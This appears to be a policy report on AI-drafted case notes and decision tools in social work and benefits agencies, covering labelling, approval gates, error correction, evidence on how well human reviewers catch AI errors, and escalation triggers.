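The label should record whether the tool transcribed, summarised or composed the passage, and whether the worker then changed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that, in the Cornwall case, the Family Court accepted that help with presentation can be hard to tell apart from AI authorship, so a label that reads only "AI-assisted" would be of little use. The label should also give the source, the tool's name and version, the approver and the time of approval.

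The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, offers a useful comparison because people increasingly send it documents written with AI. *AI In Planning Casework* (Haycock, 2026) traces how the Inspectorate's guidance changed. In 2024 the guidance required labels in the body of the document. In February 2026 a short statement replaced them. Since September, parties have had to use that statement to identify the affected paragraphs, confirm what checks they made, and accept responsibility for accuracy. They no longer have to name the AI tool.

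A separate statement works for a document that people read as a whole, but workers copy individual passages from case notes into assessments and court reports, so each passage needs its own label. An agency also has good reason to keep the tool's name and version. If it discovers in November that an update in June sometimes dropped the word "not", it will have to find every note that version drafted. MedSWFlow could not yet support such a search, since Mao and colleagues list model logging and prompt version tracking as future work.

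Labels would also help a social worker who has to explain her evidence. The Civil Justice Council's proposals would require expert witnesses in civil cases to declare any AI use that influenced the substance of their reports. If the family courts adopted a similar rule, a social worker could check the labels on three-year-old notes instead of relying on memory.

Readers may distrust every labelled note, even those a worker checked carefully, or they may stop noticing the labels once most notes have one. Labels that distinguish unedited AI text from text the worker rewrote would help readers judge where to look closely.

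### A false statement about self-harm

Suppose a social worker visits Leah, who is 14, and her mother. The mother says Leah has "cut herself off" from her friends since they moved house. The AI tool's draft states that Leah has been cutting herself.

Without a gate, the tool saves the note straight to the file. That evening a colleague on the out-of-hours team reads it and adds a self-harm warning. The next day the school receives the warning and takes Leah out of class to talk to her. The social worker who made the visit may not learn of the mistake until the mother rings to complain.

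Now suppose the software has a single "approve" button at the bottom of the draft. The worker has two more visits that afternoon. She skims the page, sees that the names and dates are right, and presses the button. The same false sentence enters the record with her name attached. Colleagues are likely to trust it more than unapproved AI text, because a professional who met Leah appears to have confirmed it. Requiring approval keeps the error out of the record if the worker notices it, but nothing on the screen draws her attention to that sentence.

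When the software links each claim to its source, the screen shows the mother's words beside the sentence about cutting. The software also treats self-harm as a risk entry, which the worker would have to enter herself rather than approve with the rest of the note. She plays ten seconds of audio, hears "cut herself off from her friends", and corrects the note.

This could still fail if the software does not recognise the sentence as a risk entry, or if the worker sees the word "cut" in the transcript and assumes that the draft was right. Source links also do not show what the tool omitted. If the mother also mentioned an eviction notice and the draft left it out, there would be no claim to check. A list of passages in the recording that the draft did not use would give the worker a chance to notice the omission, although most of the list would be small talk.

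A worker who spends 15 seconds checking each claim in a 40-claim draft needs ten minutes. If the gate requires her to open the source only for the eight claims that concern risk, money or exact words, she needs two minutes. With this lighter check, she would catch the sentence about Leah but might miss a false remark about who collects Leah from school, which could matter just as much in a custody dispute.

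### Correcting copies that have left the agency

Suppose the office has only the single button, and nobody finds the error for two months. By then, a colleague has copied the sentence into an assessment, and the council's lawyer has filed that assessment in court. The family has moved again, and the council has emailed the file to the new area. Leah's mother reads the court papers and objects. The recording still exists, so the worker listens to it and agrees with her.

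She corrects the original note first. The system creates a new version and hides the old one from ordinary view, but does not destroy it. A court or auditor may need the old version to understand why the council contacted the school. Access to it should be limited, and AI tools should not be able to read it, or the false sentence could turn up in the next summary.

The system then has to find the copies. If the label stayed with the passage when the colleague copied it, a search will find the assessment. The software should not silently change the assessment, because its conclusions may rest on the false sentence. The author has to reread the assessment and decide whether its conclusions still hold.

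Copies outside the agency are harder to trace, so the council needs an export log that lists each document it sent, with the version, recipient and date. If the log shows that a document containing the incorrect sentence went to court, the council's lawyer has to tell the judge and the other parties and file corrected evidence. If the judge has already made an interim order partly because of that sentence, only a court can reconsider the order.

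The log also leads to the new council, which may have saved the email attachment, retyped parts of it, and passed them on. Mondaq's *Children's Social Care Needs Safer Data Sharing* reports on a Local Government Association survey to which 110 of 151 eligible English authorities responded in late 2025. Of these, 71 per cent received safeguarding data from outside partners as email attachments, and only a quarter used automated methods. The correction will probably arrive as another email, which someone must match to the right child. That can be difficult, since 60 per cent of the authorities named missing or inconsistently used identifiers, such as NHS numbers, as a barrier to sharing data.

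Data protection law in the UK and EU generally requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell the recipients, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Sending the email may satisfy that duty, but it doesn't remove the sentence from anyone's file. The council should ask each recipient to confirm the change and keep the correction open until they do. It should also ask them to replace the passage rather than file the correction underneath. If both versions stay on file, an AI tool that summarises them might describe Leah as having a disputed history of self-harm.

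### Delay, habit and duplicate files

The approval requirement should apply only to AI output, because a colleague on duty overnight can't use a draft that is still waiting for approval. A worker who learns something urgent can type two lines directly into the record and review the AI draft in the morning. If she falls ill before approving it, a manager can see that the note is outstanding and assign someone to talk to her or repeat the visit. The manager should not approve the draft for her, because someone who wasn't there could check it only against the recording.

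In an office that makes 100 benefit cuts a week, a ten-minute second approval for each would take almost 17 hours, nearly half of one person's working week. That seems reasonable for decisions that could leave someone without food, but it would be hard to justify for routine changes of address.

A worker who receives 20 drafts a day may also start approving them without reading, and extra warnings can make this worse if most are false alarms. In AgentRunner, the AI reviewer objected wrongly in 5 to 8 per cent of cases, so Pan and Hou let trusted users release a blocked action with one click. In a case record, that would amount to the single "approve" button again. It would be better to interrupt workers less often and to require a step such as opening the source for the few entries that could do serious harm.

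Holding areas also create more files. The recording, transcript, draft and approved note may all contain the same false sentence, and the worker may have saved a copy on her laptop. MedSWFlow exports its drafts as Word documents, which are easy to edit but can easily be left in a downloads folder. Building the AI into the case management system reduces the number of copies but makes the agency more dependent on its supplier. Mondaq reports that two companies dominate the market for these systems in England. A council may therefore have little power to insist on a proper gate between drafts and the record, though councils that bought together would have more.

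The simplest policy is to delete the draft soon after approval and keep only the final note and its label. This loses the differences between draft and note, which are the best evidence of what workers correct. An agency could instead keep both versions for a small random sample of cases, under tight access rules, and delete the other drafts.

### Keep the recording or delete it?

The recording settled the dispute about Leah, and a recording could equally protect a worker if a client denied having said something. An agency that deletes its recordings quickly also cannot measure later how often its notes were wrong.

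Recordings are also far more intrusive than notes. An hour-long recording in a family's home may capture a child crying, a neighbour's medical news and an argument in the next room, most of which a note would leave out. If the agency keeps the audio for years, lawyers may search it for remarks to use against a parent, and a data breach would expose people's voices as well as their circumstances. Some clients would say less if they knew the recording would last as long as the file. Binti advertises that its AI doesn't store customer data. This is good for privacy, but it means the agency must decide for itself what to keep for checking.

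A fixed deletion date is simple, but it may come before a case ends. The law in England allows 26 weeks (182 days) for most care proceedings, and courts can extend that period. Under Beam's 120-day limit, a recording made in the first week could be deleted well before the final hearing.

It makes more sense to tie deletion to the chance to object. The agency would give the client the approved note, keep the recording for a stated period, and then delete it unless someone has disputed the note or a court case is under way. For SNAP, the period should be at least 90 days, the time clients generally have to request a hearing. When the period ends, the agency could keep the few seconds of audio behind a quotation or a risk entry and delete the rest. Short clips can mislead without context, so the worker should choose them while the whole recording still exists, and the client should be able to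 ask the agency to keep more of the conversation.

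## What does human review catch?

A write gate can ensure that a caseworker approves every AI draft, but she may still miss its errors. In US studies, caseworkers who answered policy questions with a chatbot's help often accepted its wrong answers. Child protection staff who used a risk score corrected some of its worst errors, probably because they had information about the family that the software lacked.

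### When a chatbot gives a wrong answer

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. The caseworkers had four years' experience on average. They help people apply for SNAP and many other programmes, while government staff decide the claims.

The researchers first compiled 770 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. They took the topics from federal data on mistakes in real cases, such as unreported income and misapplied deductions, so the questions were harder than a caseworker's usual ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, drafted the questions, and two former SNAP auditors confirmed each answer. One question was whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. She can only if she is 60 or over or has a legally recognised disability.

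Each caseworker answered 45 questions. The researchers asked them not to use Google, chatbots or other tools. A randomly chosen 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The suggestions came from real OpenAI models, but the researchers decided in advance which would be right. This let them set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53 per cent (21 wrong suggestions) to 100 per cent.

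| Chatbot's accuracy | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% | 8 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% | 24 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% | 27 |

Even a poor chatbot raised caseworkers' scores a little on average. Most of the gain came by the time the chatbot was 80 to 93 per cent accurate, and a nearly perfect one added only three more points. Gosciak and colleagues call this levelling off the "AI underreliance plateau", because caseworkers ignored many correct suggestions. On hard questions, caseworkers scored 22 per cent without a chatbot and only 65 per cent with one that was always right.

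Caseworkers also accepted suggestions they should have rejected. For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare caseworkers' accuracy with a right suggestion, a wrong one and none. Caseworkers answered 38 per cent of these questions correctly on their own, 73 per cent with a right suggestion and about one in five with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, cutting accuracy from 75 per cent to about 30 per cent. The paper describes this as a two-thirds reduction, but those figures make it 60 per cent. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but wrong suggestions also lowered accuracy on the medium and hard questions.

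The caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They reported following its suggestions about 70 per cent of the time, and how often they agreed with it did not change significantly with its quality. More experienced caseworkers did little better than newer ones.

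On this test, human review could make a good chatbot's answers worse. Caseworkers in the middle group averaged 73 per cent, although their chatbot was right at least 80 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that an agency can do without caseworkers, because the test conditions were unusually easy for the chatbot. The researchers supplied the client's details and the possible answers, and chose the most helpful correct suggestions. When they tested a chatbot that Nava had built for Los Angeles caseworkers on 89 of the questions, it got 85 per cent right with multiple-choice options and 76 per cent without them. A real client may also leave out a fact that decides her case, and a caseworker can ask her for it.

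The test was also difficult because the caseworkers could not open the policy manual and the researchers had picked the most plausible wrong suggestions they could find. Nobody would lose benefits over a wrong answer, and 37 per cent of participants failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions. The researchers kept these participants in the main results because real caseworkers are distracted too, and the results were similar without them. One of the authors works at Nava Labs, and a third of the participants had taken part in a pilot of Nava's chatbot.

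The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who check an answer from memory, but it does not show how they would do with the rule in front of them. The researchers are now studying whether citations improve accuracy. Reading citations would take time, however, and these caseworkers spent a median of only 37 seconds per question with the chatbot, compared with 38 seconds without it.

### Trusting the software too much or too little

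Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on software, can lead a worker to make a wrong decision or miss a problem. A benefits worker might cut a client's payments because the software flagged a discrepancy, although a payslip in the file explains it. The worker might also pass over a case that the software did not flag, even though the client's stated rent is higher than the client's income. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased this reliance, while holding people accountable for their decisions reduced it.

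People can also trust software too little, especially after watching it repeat a mistake. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where there is usually a right answer. Research on algorithm aversion has mostly used forecasts, such as how well a student will do on a course. Casework involves both kinds of question, since a SNAP rule has a right answer but nobody can be certain whether a child will be safe next year.

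An agency that warns its staff about automation bias may get them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. The Los Angeles caseworkers already rejected many correct suggestions, and a general warning could have made this worse. They needed a way to tell which suggestions were wrong.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. Workers on the county's child protection hotline decide which reports to "screen in", meaning that an investigator will visit the family. They have the caller's account and can search hundreds of details in county records. The tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20.

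The score came from two models trained on reports made between 2010 and 2014. One estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home, and the other the chance that someone would report the child again. The models used information about past child welfare cases, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. Workers saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen also showed the words "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

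The county later discovered that the live system had sometimes read information in its database as zero. Most of the resulting scores were close to correct, but some were far off. Researchers could not ethically have given hotline workers false scores about real children, so the fault was a rare chance to see how workers responded to wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to December 2017. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding cases where the law required an investigation.

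The workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45 per cent of reports both before and after it was introduced, but they chose different ones. When the researchers recalculated the scores, they found that the share of reports investigated among those that met the threshold for the mandatory label had risen from 58 to 71 per cent. Of the reports that actually showed the label on screen, workers investigated 66 per cent and overrode the label on the rest.

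Workers were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60 per cent of the reports that should have scored higher, and around 30 per cent of the others. Their concern seems to have been justified. Among the families it investigated in this band, the agency offered services to more than half of those with wrongly low scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

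Workers were less successful at correcting scores that were too high, so a family with such a score could not count on a worker to fix it. Workers clearly resisted these scores only in the highest band, and they still screened in 57 per cent of the reports mistakenly given the mandatory label. Some of those families may have needed a visit for another reason, and the study can't show how many the county would have investigated without the label.

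The recalculated score is only a forecast, so a worker who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues also studied past events they did not control, so it is hard to say why the workers did well. They think it mattered that workers could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, which had the correct history. Those workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Someone hired later, who has never made the decision without a score, might not do as well.

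*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the county workers' decisions with those the tool would have produced alone, and found that the workers reduced the disparity between Black and white children. A post of the same title by the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes one worker who searched parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought a prison term from ten years earlier had no bearing on the present. The tool could not set aside old information in this way. The county later corrected the data behind the study, and the researchers' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) confirmed the main findings.

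Rittenhouse (2026) instead compared decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it. The tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home. This result is consistent with the earlier one if workers with the tool made more equal decisions than either the workers or the tool would have made alone. Decisions could have become worse for everyone even as the gap narrowed, but Rittenhouse's analysis of the errors suggests that both groups benefited.

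The tool appears to still be in use, since Rittenhouse's paper, accepted in May 2026, describes it in the present tense. But the evidence on wrong scores comes from the first 17 months of the original version.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. This is evidently the Colorado trial that Rhema Vaithianathan described as independent research. The two economists ran the analysis, but Vaithianathan's centre built the tool and handled the random assignment, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein.

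The county already used teams of about five people to decide which reports to investigate. For roughly half of families, chosen at random, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. A score of 20 meant a 48 per cent chance that the county would remove the child from home within two years, while a score of 15 meant 14 per cent. The software calculated the score from the family's history, without using the new allegation. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

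The researchers used statewide hospital records to follow 4,681 children. They combined six warning signs of abuse or neglect, including injuries, drug exposure and avoidable emergency visits, into a single index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the tool. Injury admissions fell by 21 per cent, which would mean about 34 fewer for every 1,000 children.

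These results are encouraging but not yet conclusive. If the tool had no effect, a difference in the index at least this large would occur by chance about 4.6 per cent of the time (p = 0.046). The result for injuries narrowly misses the conventional 5 per cent cut-off (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills registered the six warning signs before the trial, but not how they would combine them. They found no clear change in repeat reports or removals, and the trial was too small to rule out a change in removals.

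With the tool, the teams investigated the same share of families overall as without it, and did not significantly increase visits to high-scoring ones. Yet the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than such children did without the tool. Among the children they visited, investigators found existing injuries in about 11 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent without the tool. The teams also wrote more in their notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills think the score saved staff some of the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could concentrate on how the new allegation fitted it.

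The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had always investigated the highest-scoring children. Even with assumptions that favoured the software, this approach did no better than the teams with the tool, though the difference was not statistically significant. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. The results for Black children are much less certain, because the trial included only 170 of them.

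### Why did the child protection staff do better?

The Colorado and Los Angeles results are more similar than they first appear, because both experiments found that people made better decisions on average with AI's help. But in Colorado, Grimon and Mills did not count misleading scores or check how teams responded to them. A team could have followed a bad score for one family and still made better decisions overall, just as the Los Angeles caseworkers did with a chatbot that was often wrong. Allegheny County is therefore the fairest comparison for catching errors.

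Hotline workers there had information that was missing from the score. If a caller described a child with fresh burns, a score of 4 was no reason to ignore the report. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only a question and whatever they remembered of the rules, so they had nothing else to consult when the chatbot contradicted them.

A score also leaves the worker more to do than an answer does. It gives some information about a family's past, but the worker still has to decide whether the new report justifies a visit. The chatbot's suggestion answered the whole question and gave a reason, so a caseworker who agreed with it could select that answer and move on.

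The Colorado teams also had more time. About a quarter of their discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, and the members had to agree unanimously. Several people had a chance to object before the team decided. But the experiment did not compare teams with individuals, so it cannot show how much this helped.

AI-drafted case notes fall between the two settings. A social worker who visited the family knows things the draft leaves out, as the Allegheny workers did. But the draft is finished prose, and she can approve it with one click, much as the Los Angeles caseworkers could accept an answer.

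### Can a promise of human review make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms (Green, 2021). He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight required, and that the policies can therefore legitimise software that an agency should not use.

A promise of human review can get a bad tool adopted and give both its supplier and its buyer an excuse when it causes harm. Suppose a benefits agency wants to buy a tool that flags fraud. Critics object that it will accuse innocent people, so the agency promises that a member of staff will check every flag. This seems to meet the objection, so the tool goes live without anyone having to show that staff can spot a false accusation. If it later harms someone, the supplier can say that its product only gave advice, and the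 agency can blame the worker who approved the flag.

Green would instead require the agency, before it adopts the tool, to justify using an algorithm for the task at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Most of the legal duties on human review require a competent reviewer rather than proof that reviewers catch errors, so an agency can usually comply without meeting Green's standard.

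One reply to Green is that people can oversee algorithms, at least under some conditions. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a version of this case before his article appeared. Grimon and Mills were not answering him, but their trial suggests that human judgement can add something to an algorithm's score. Green could accept both findings without giving up his argument, because they are the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. The findings support review by trained staff who have independent information, but not review by workers who approve hundreds of flags from a single screen.

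Defenders of review can also point out that an agency might drop the reviewer and keep the algorithm. Michigan's experience with MiDAS suggests that this could be worse, because the system's fraud findings were often wrong even when staff were involved and wrong more often when the software worked alone. But this comparison leaves out the option of not using the software, which Green wants agencies to consider first.

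The stronger objection to his proposal is practical. A council would struggle to hold a public review of every tool that formats a letter or finds a missing form, and elected members could approve a proposal with as little scrutiny as a tired caseworker gives a draft. The requirement makes most sense for tools that influence an adverse decision or supply facts to the case record. For these tools, the agency should have to show how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on their review as a safeguard.

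### How much does careful checking cost?

In an illustrative case, an AI tool drafts 1,000 case notes, 50 of which contain one serious error each. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of the errors leave 20 in the record, while reviewers who catch 90 per cent leave 5. At 20 minutes per note, the review takes about 333 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

Social workers in English and Scottish councils have reported spending anywhere from two minutes to hours on checks. The next table assumes that a quick check takes five minutes and catches fewer errors than a careful one.

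| Illustrative method for 1,000 notes | Serious errors left | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reader: 20 minutes, catches 90% | 5 | 333 |
| One quick reader: 5 minutes, catches 60% | 20 | 83 |
| Two quick readers whose mistakes are unrelated | 8 | 167 |
| Two quick readers who miss the same errors | 20 | 167 |

Most pairs of readers would fall between the last two rows. They might both catch a wrong date and both miss a believable error about a client's state of mind. A second reader therefore catches fewer additional errors than we would expect if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated.

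An agency might do better to check some notes more carefully than others. Suppose 200 of the notes concern money or a risk to someone's safety, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. If reviewers check those notes carefully and the other 800 quickly, they miss 11 errors and take 133 hours. This works only if the agency can identify the riskier notes before anyone has read them closely.

Reviewers can also add mistakes. If they wrongly "correct" 2 per cent of the 950 error-free notes, they add 19 errors, almost as many as the quick reader misses. The Los Angeles caseworkers rejected enough correct suggestions to make this a real concern.

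If the tool saves 30 minutes of writing per note, or 500 hours in all, a careful check reduces the saving to 167 hours. An agency that has already used the full 500 hours to justify higher caseloads will have no time left for the check.

### Designing a better review

Some rules for human review have stronger evidence than others. In the table, "good" means researchers have tried the method with caseworkers, "fair" means the support is indirect, and "weak" means the support rests mainly on reasoning.

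| Rule | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Make a first judgement before seeing the AI's | Green cites research in its favour, and Colorado teams heard the allegation before they saw the score | Fair |
| Show the source evidence on screen | Allegheny workers could open the original records when a score was wrong | Fair |
| Protect time for review | Research in other fields links time pressure with over-reliance | Fair |
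| Give reviewers the power to refuse | Allegheny workers declined about a third of "mandatory" investigations | Fair |
| Use a second reader for adverse decisions | Larger Colorado teams had somewhat fairer results, but the county did not assign team size at random | Weak |
| Plant errors to measure detection | Gosciak and colleagues measured responses to wrong suggestions in this way | Good as a measurement, untested as a way to improve live review |

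A worker who forms her own judgement before seeing the AI's output has something to compare it with. Before a social worker opens a drafted note, she could write down the three or four things that mattered most in the visit. If the parents' arguments are on her list but not in the draft, she will see at once that the tool left them out. For a possible overpayment, the worker could check whether the pay records are consistent before she sees the software's findings. This is harder when she was given the case because the software flagged it, but the system can still hide the details of the flag, and any score, until she has looked at the evidence.

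That evidence should be the original document or recording rather than another summary. If the Allegheny tool had listed the information behind each score, the list would have contained the same false zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that such a list might have helped workers spot the fault, but that workers might also have trusted it and stopped checking the records.

Protecting time for review means limiting how many reviews each person does. A worker with four hours can do 12 careful checks of 20 minutes each, and the thirteenth should wait or go to someone else. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says that the people who oversee decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule. Benefits staff often work under similar conditions. If a manager praises them for clearing the queue quickly, they will probably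 rush their approvals.

Refusing the AI's recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If a worker can approve a benefit cut with one click but has to write a page to reject it, the design favours the cut. Workers should have to give a short reason either way. Allegheny County required a supervisor's agreement only when a worker declined a mandatory investigation, and we can't tell from the study how many more workers would have declined without that step. Managers should still check a sample of overrides, because workers can reject good advice.

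The second reader of an adverse decision should examine the evidence and reach a conclusion before learning what the first reader decided. Otherwise the second reader is checking a colleague's opinion and may approve it with little scrutiny.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The Los Angeles researchers could measure mistakes because they knew which suggestions were wrong. An agency can test its own staff the same way. It takes drafts from closed cases, removes identifying details, and checks each draft against its source. Then it inserts errors into some of them, such as a monthly wage recorded as a weekly one, a missing "not" or an invented remark. It should also delete important facts from a few drafts, since reviewers need to notice omissions as well as false statements.

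Staff review the drafts containing planted errors alongside sound ones, with the same sources and time limits as in their normal work. The agency records how many errors they catch, how many correct passages they change, and how long they take. Staff should know that tests take place but not which drafts are part of one. The test drafts must stay out of the real case record. Planting a false report of self-harm in a live case would be reckless, because a conscientious worker might phone the family before anyone could stop her.

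Small tests give only rough estimates of how many errors staff catch. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 46 to 74 per cent. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to 53 to 67 per cent. A small council might need to combine its results with those of other councils that use the same tool.

The result also helps an agency estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 60 per cent of planted errors, and the same reviewers find 30 serious errors in 1,000 real notes. The notes probably contained about 50 serious errors, so about 20 are still in the record. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Invented examples are often too obvious, so the agency should copy mistakes that clients or later workers have found in its own files.

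If managers use the tests to punish individuals, staff will look for signs of a planted error instead of reading the notes properly. The results are more useful for finding faults in the process. If a whole team misses incorrect wage figures, the agency can put the payslip beside the draft and run the test again. It should also repeat the test after the software improves. Once only 5 notes in 1,000 contain a serious error, a worker who reviews 12 a day could go more than three weeks without seeing one and may be less likely to notice the next one.

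## What should trigger escalation to a person?

An escalation trigger takes a case out of the ordinary review queue when it can't wait for a worker to reach it. The agency has to decide in advance who receives the case, how soon that person must act, what happens to the client's help in the meantime, and what happens if nobody responds. Missouri's food assistance programme shows how much harm a bad decision on the last point can do.

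### When the queue is full

SNAP applicants normally have to complete an interview, and many in Missouri tried to do so by phone. KCUR (2024), a Kansas City public radio station, reported that the state automatically denied applications if the interview was not completed within 30 days, even if applicants had called and failed to get through. The phone system turned callers away when the interview line was full, including 64,053 calls in July 2023, according to a federal court judgment published by Justia. The line was open until 6 p.m., but in the first half of that year it routinely began turning people away by 2 p.m.

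In March 2025, callers who got into the queue waited an average of 50 minutes, and the system turned away 50,488 calls. The judge wrote that the state had rejected 48 per cent of applications solely for a missed interview. He probably meant 48 per cent of rejections, since that was the figure the state had to report to him.

The US District Court for the Western District of Missouri's *Order* (2025) bars Missouri from denying a SNAP application for lack of an interview if the applicant has made reasonable attempts to complete one. Two calls that the system turned away count as reasonable attempts, as do two waits on hold of more than 15 minutes each. The state must offer appointments to callers it turns away, and if the earliest appointment falls after day 30, the application stays open until then. NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025),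 a statement from the applicants' lawyers, says that 37 per cent of denials in September 2025 were still solely for a missed interview. Courthouse News Service's *Missouri resists SNAP reforms at Eighth Circuit* reports that the state has contested the order in a federal appeals court.

An agency could easily recreate this problem with AI if the software marks a case "needs a person", nobody reviews it, and a timer closes it. The court's rule is a good default here too, because it stops the agency from treating its own failure to answer as the client's failure. If someone already receives a benefit, it should continue at the current rate until a person decides otherwise. SNAP benefits end by law on a fixed date unless the state renews them, so the software has to escalate those cases weeks before that date. A new applicant has no payment to continue, so she should keep her original application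 date while a manager takes over the case.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used to suspend payments in every case its fraud detection tool flagged. Neil Couling, a senior official, told MPs in January 2024 that the department had stopped doing this after feedback from claimants and elected representatives, according to Big Issue.

### Six kinds of trigger

The deadlines in this table are proposals for an agency to test against its own staffing. Any shorter legal deadline overrides them. If someone is in immediate danger, whoever learns of it first should call the emergency services.

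| Trigger | Who receives it | Deadline | Until then | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content:** a client discloses abuse, self-harm or domestic violence | Duty safeguarding worker | Accept within 15 minutes, make safe contact within an hour | Any worker present stays with the client, and other help continues | The system phones the duty manager, then the out-of-hours team |
| **Consequence:** the software proposes an adverse decision | An official with the power to reject it | 5 working days | Existing help continues | The proposal lapses and a manager takes the case |
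| **Uncertainty:** evidence is missing or conflicts | The client's caseworker | 3 working days | The agency provides whatever is not in dispute | A supervisor takes the case, and the agency does not refuse help because of the gap |
| **Access:** a client needs an interpreter or a disability adjustment | A worker who can arrange it | Next working day | The client's deadlines stop running | A manager books outside help |
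| **Request:** a client or worker asks for a person | Caseworker on duty | 20 minutes by phone, or an appointment within 2 working days | The agency logs the request and keeps the case open | A supervisor calls the client |
| **System fault:** a run of errors or a changed model | A named person who can switch the system off | 1 hour | Staff do the task by hand | The affected function switches off automatically |

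The consequence trigger is the most reliable because it applies to every adverse decision, whether or not the software detects anything unusual. The access trigger can be almost as reliable if the agency records a client's language and disability needs once, with her agreement, and acts on them every time. This spares clients who speak little English from having to ask for an interpreter in English.

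When someone discloses domestic violence, the system should send nothing until a worker has established a safe way to contact them, because an automatic text thanking them for the disclosure could reach the partner they are afraid of. A case can also involve more than one trigger. If a man tells a benefits worker that he is thinking of suicide because of an overpayment letter, the safeguarding worker should see him first and the agency should put the debt on hold.

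A language model's stated confidence may not match how often it is right, so it may be a poor basis for the uncertainty trigger. The model generates "90 per cent confident" as text, much as it generates the answer. If it attaches that number to 200 answers and only 150 are correct, a rule that escalates answers below 90 per cent will let 50 mistakes through. An agency can check stated confidence against accuracy on closed cases before relying on it. It can also use other signs of uncertainty, such as a missing payslip, a disagreement between two documents, or an answer without a source.

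### How many false alarms are worth one urgent case?

The DWP already uses the content of claimants' messages and letters as a trigger for escalation. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that the department uses software to predict from the words in a message whether someone claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, may be at risk of harm. Claimants send about two million messages a month. The department's public record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, describes another tool that scans claimants' letters and gives trained staff a daily list of people who may be vulnerable. Ordinary casework continues alongside the scanner, so a client it misses has the same chance of help as before, as long as staff keep looking for vulnerable people themselves.

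A tool's threshold is the setting that determines how easily it raises a flag. In an invented example, an agency receives 10,000 contacts, of which 100 are urgent. The tool flags 90 per cent of the urgent contacts and 5 per cent of the rest, which gives 90 correct flags, 495 false ones and 10 missed cases. The tool catches most of the urgent cases, but only 90 of its 585 flags, about 15 per cent, are correct. The next table compares this setting with two others, also invented, and assumes that a worker needs 20 minutes to check each flag.

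| Setting | Urgent cases flagged | Urgent cases missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: flags 70% of urgent cases, 1% of the rest | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% | 56 |
| Middle: flags 90% and 5% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% | 195 |
| Sensitive: flags 97% and 15% | 97 | 3 | 1,485 | 6% | 527 |

The middle setting finds 20 more urgent cases than the strict one and takes about 7 extra staff hours for each. The sensitive setting finds another 7, but takes about 47 extra hours for each. An agency might spend that long to find a child in danger but not a missing payslip, so each trigger needs its own threshold.

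A worker with 30 hours a week to check flags would need six and a half weeks to get through the 585 flags at the middle setting. If the 10,000 contacts arrive in one week, checking the flags that week would take seven people. Meeting a one-hour deadline also requires someone on duty at night. Keeping one person available around the clock takes about six people working 30 hours a week, even if the trigger rarely fires, so small agencies may have to share an out-of-hours team.

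When a team has too few staff to check every flag, a more sensitive tool can protect fewer people. With 133 hours available, the team could check 400 of the 585 flags at the middle setting. If the flags came in random order, it would reach about 62 of the urgent cases in time. At the strict setting, the team could check every flag and would reach 70 urgent cases.

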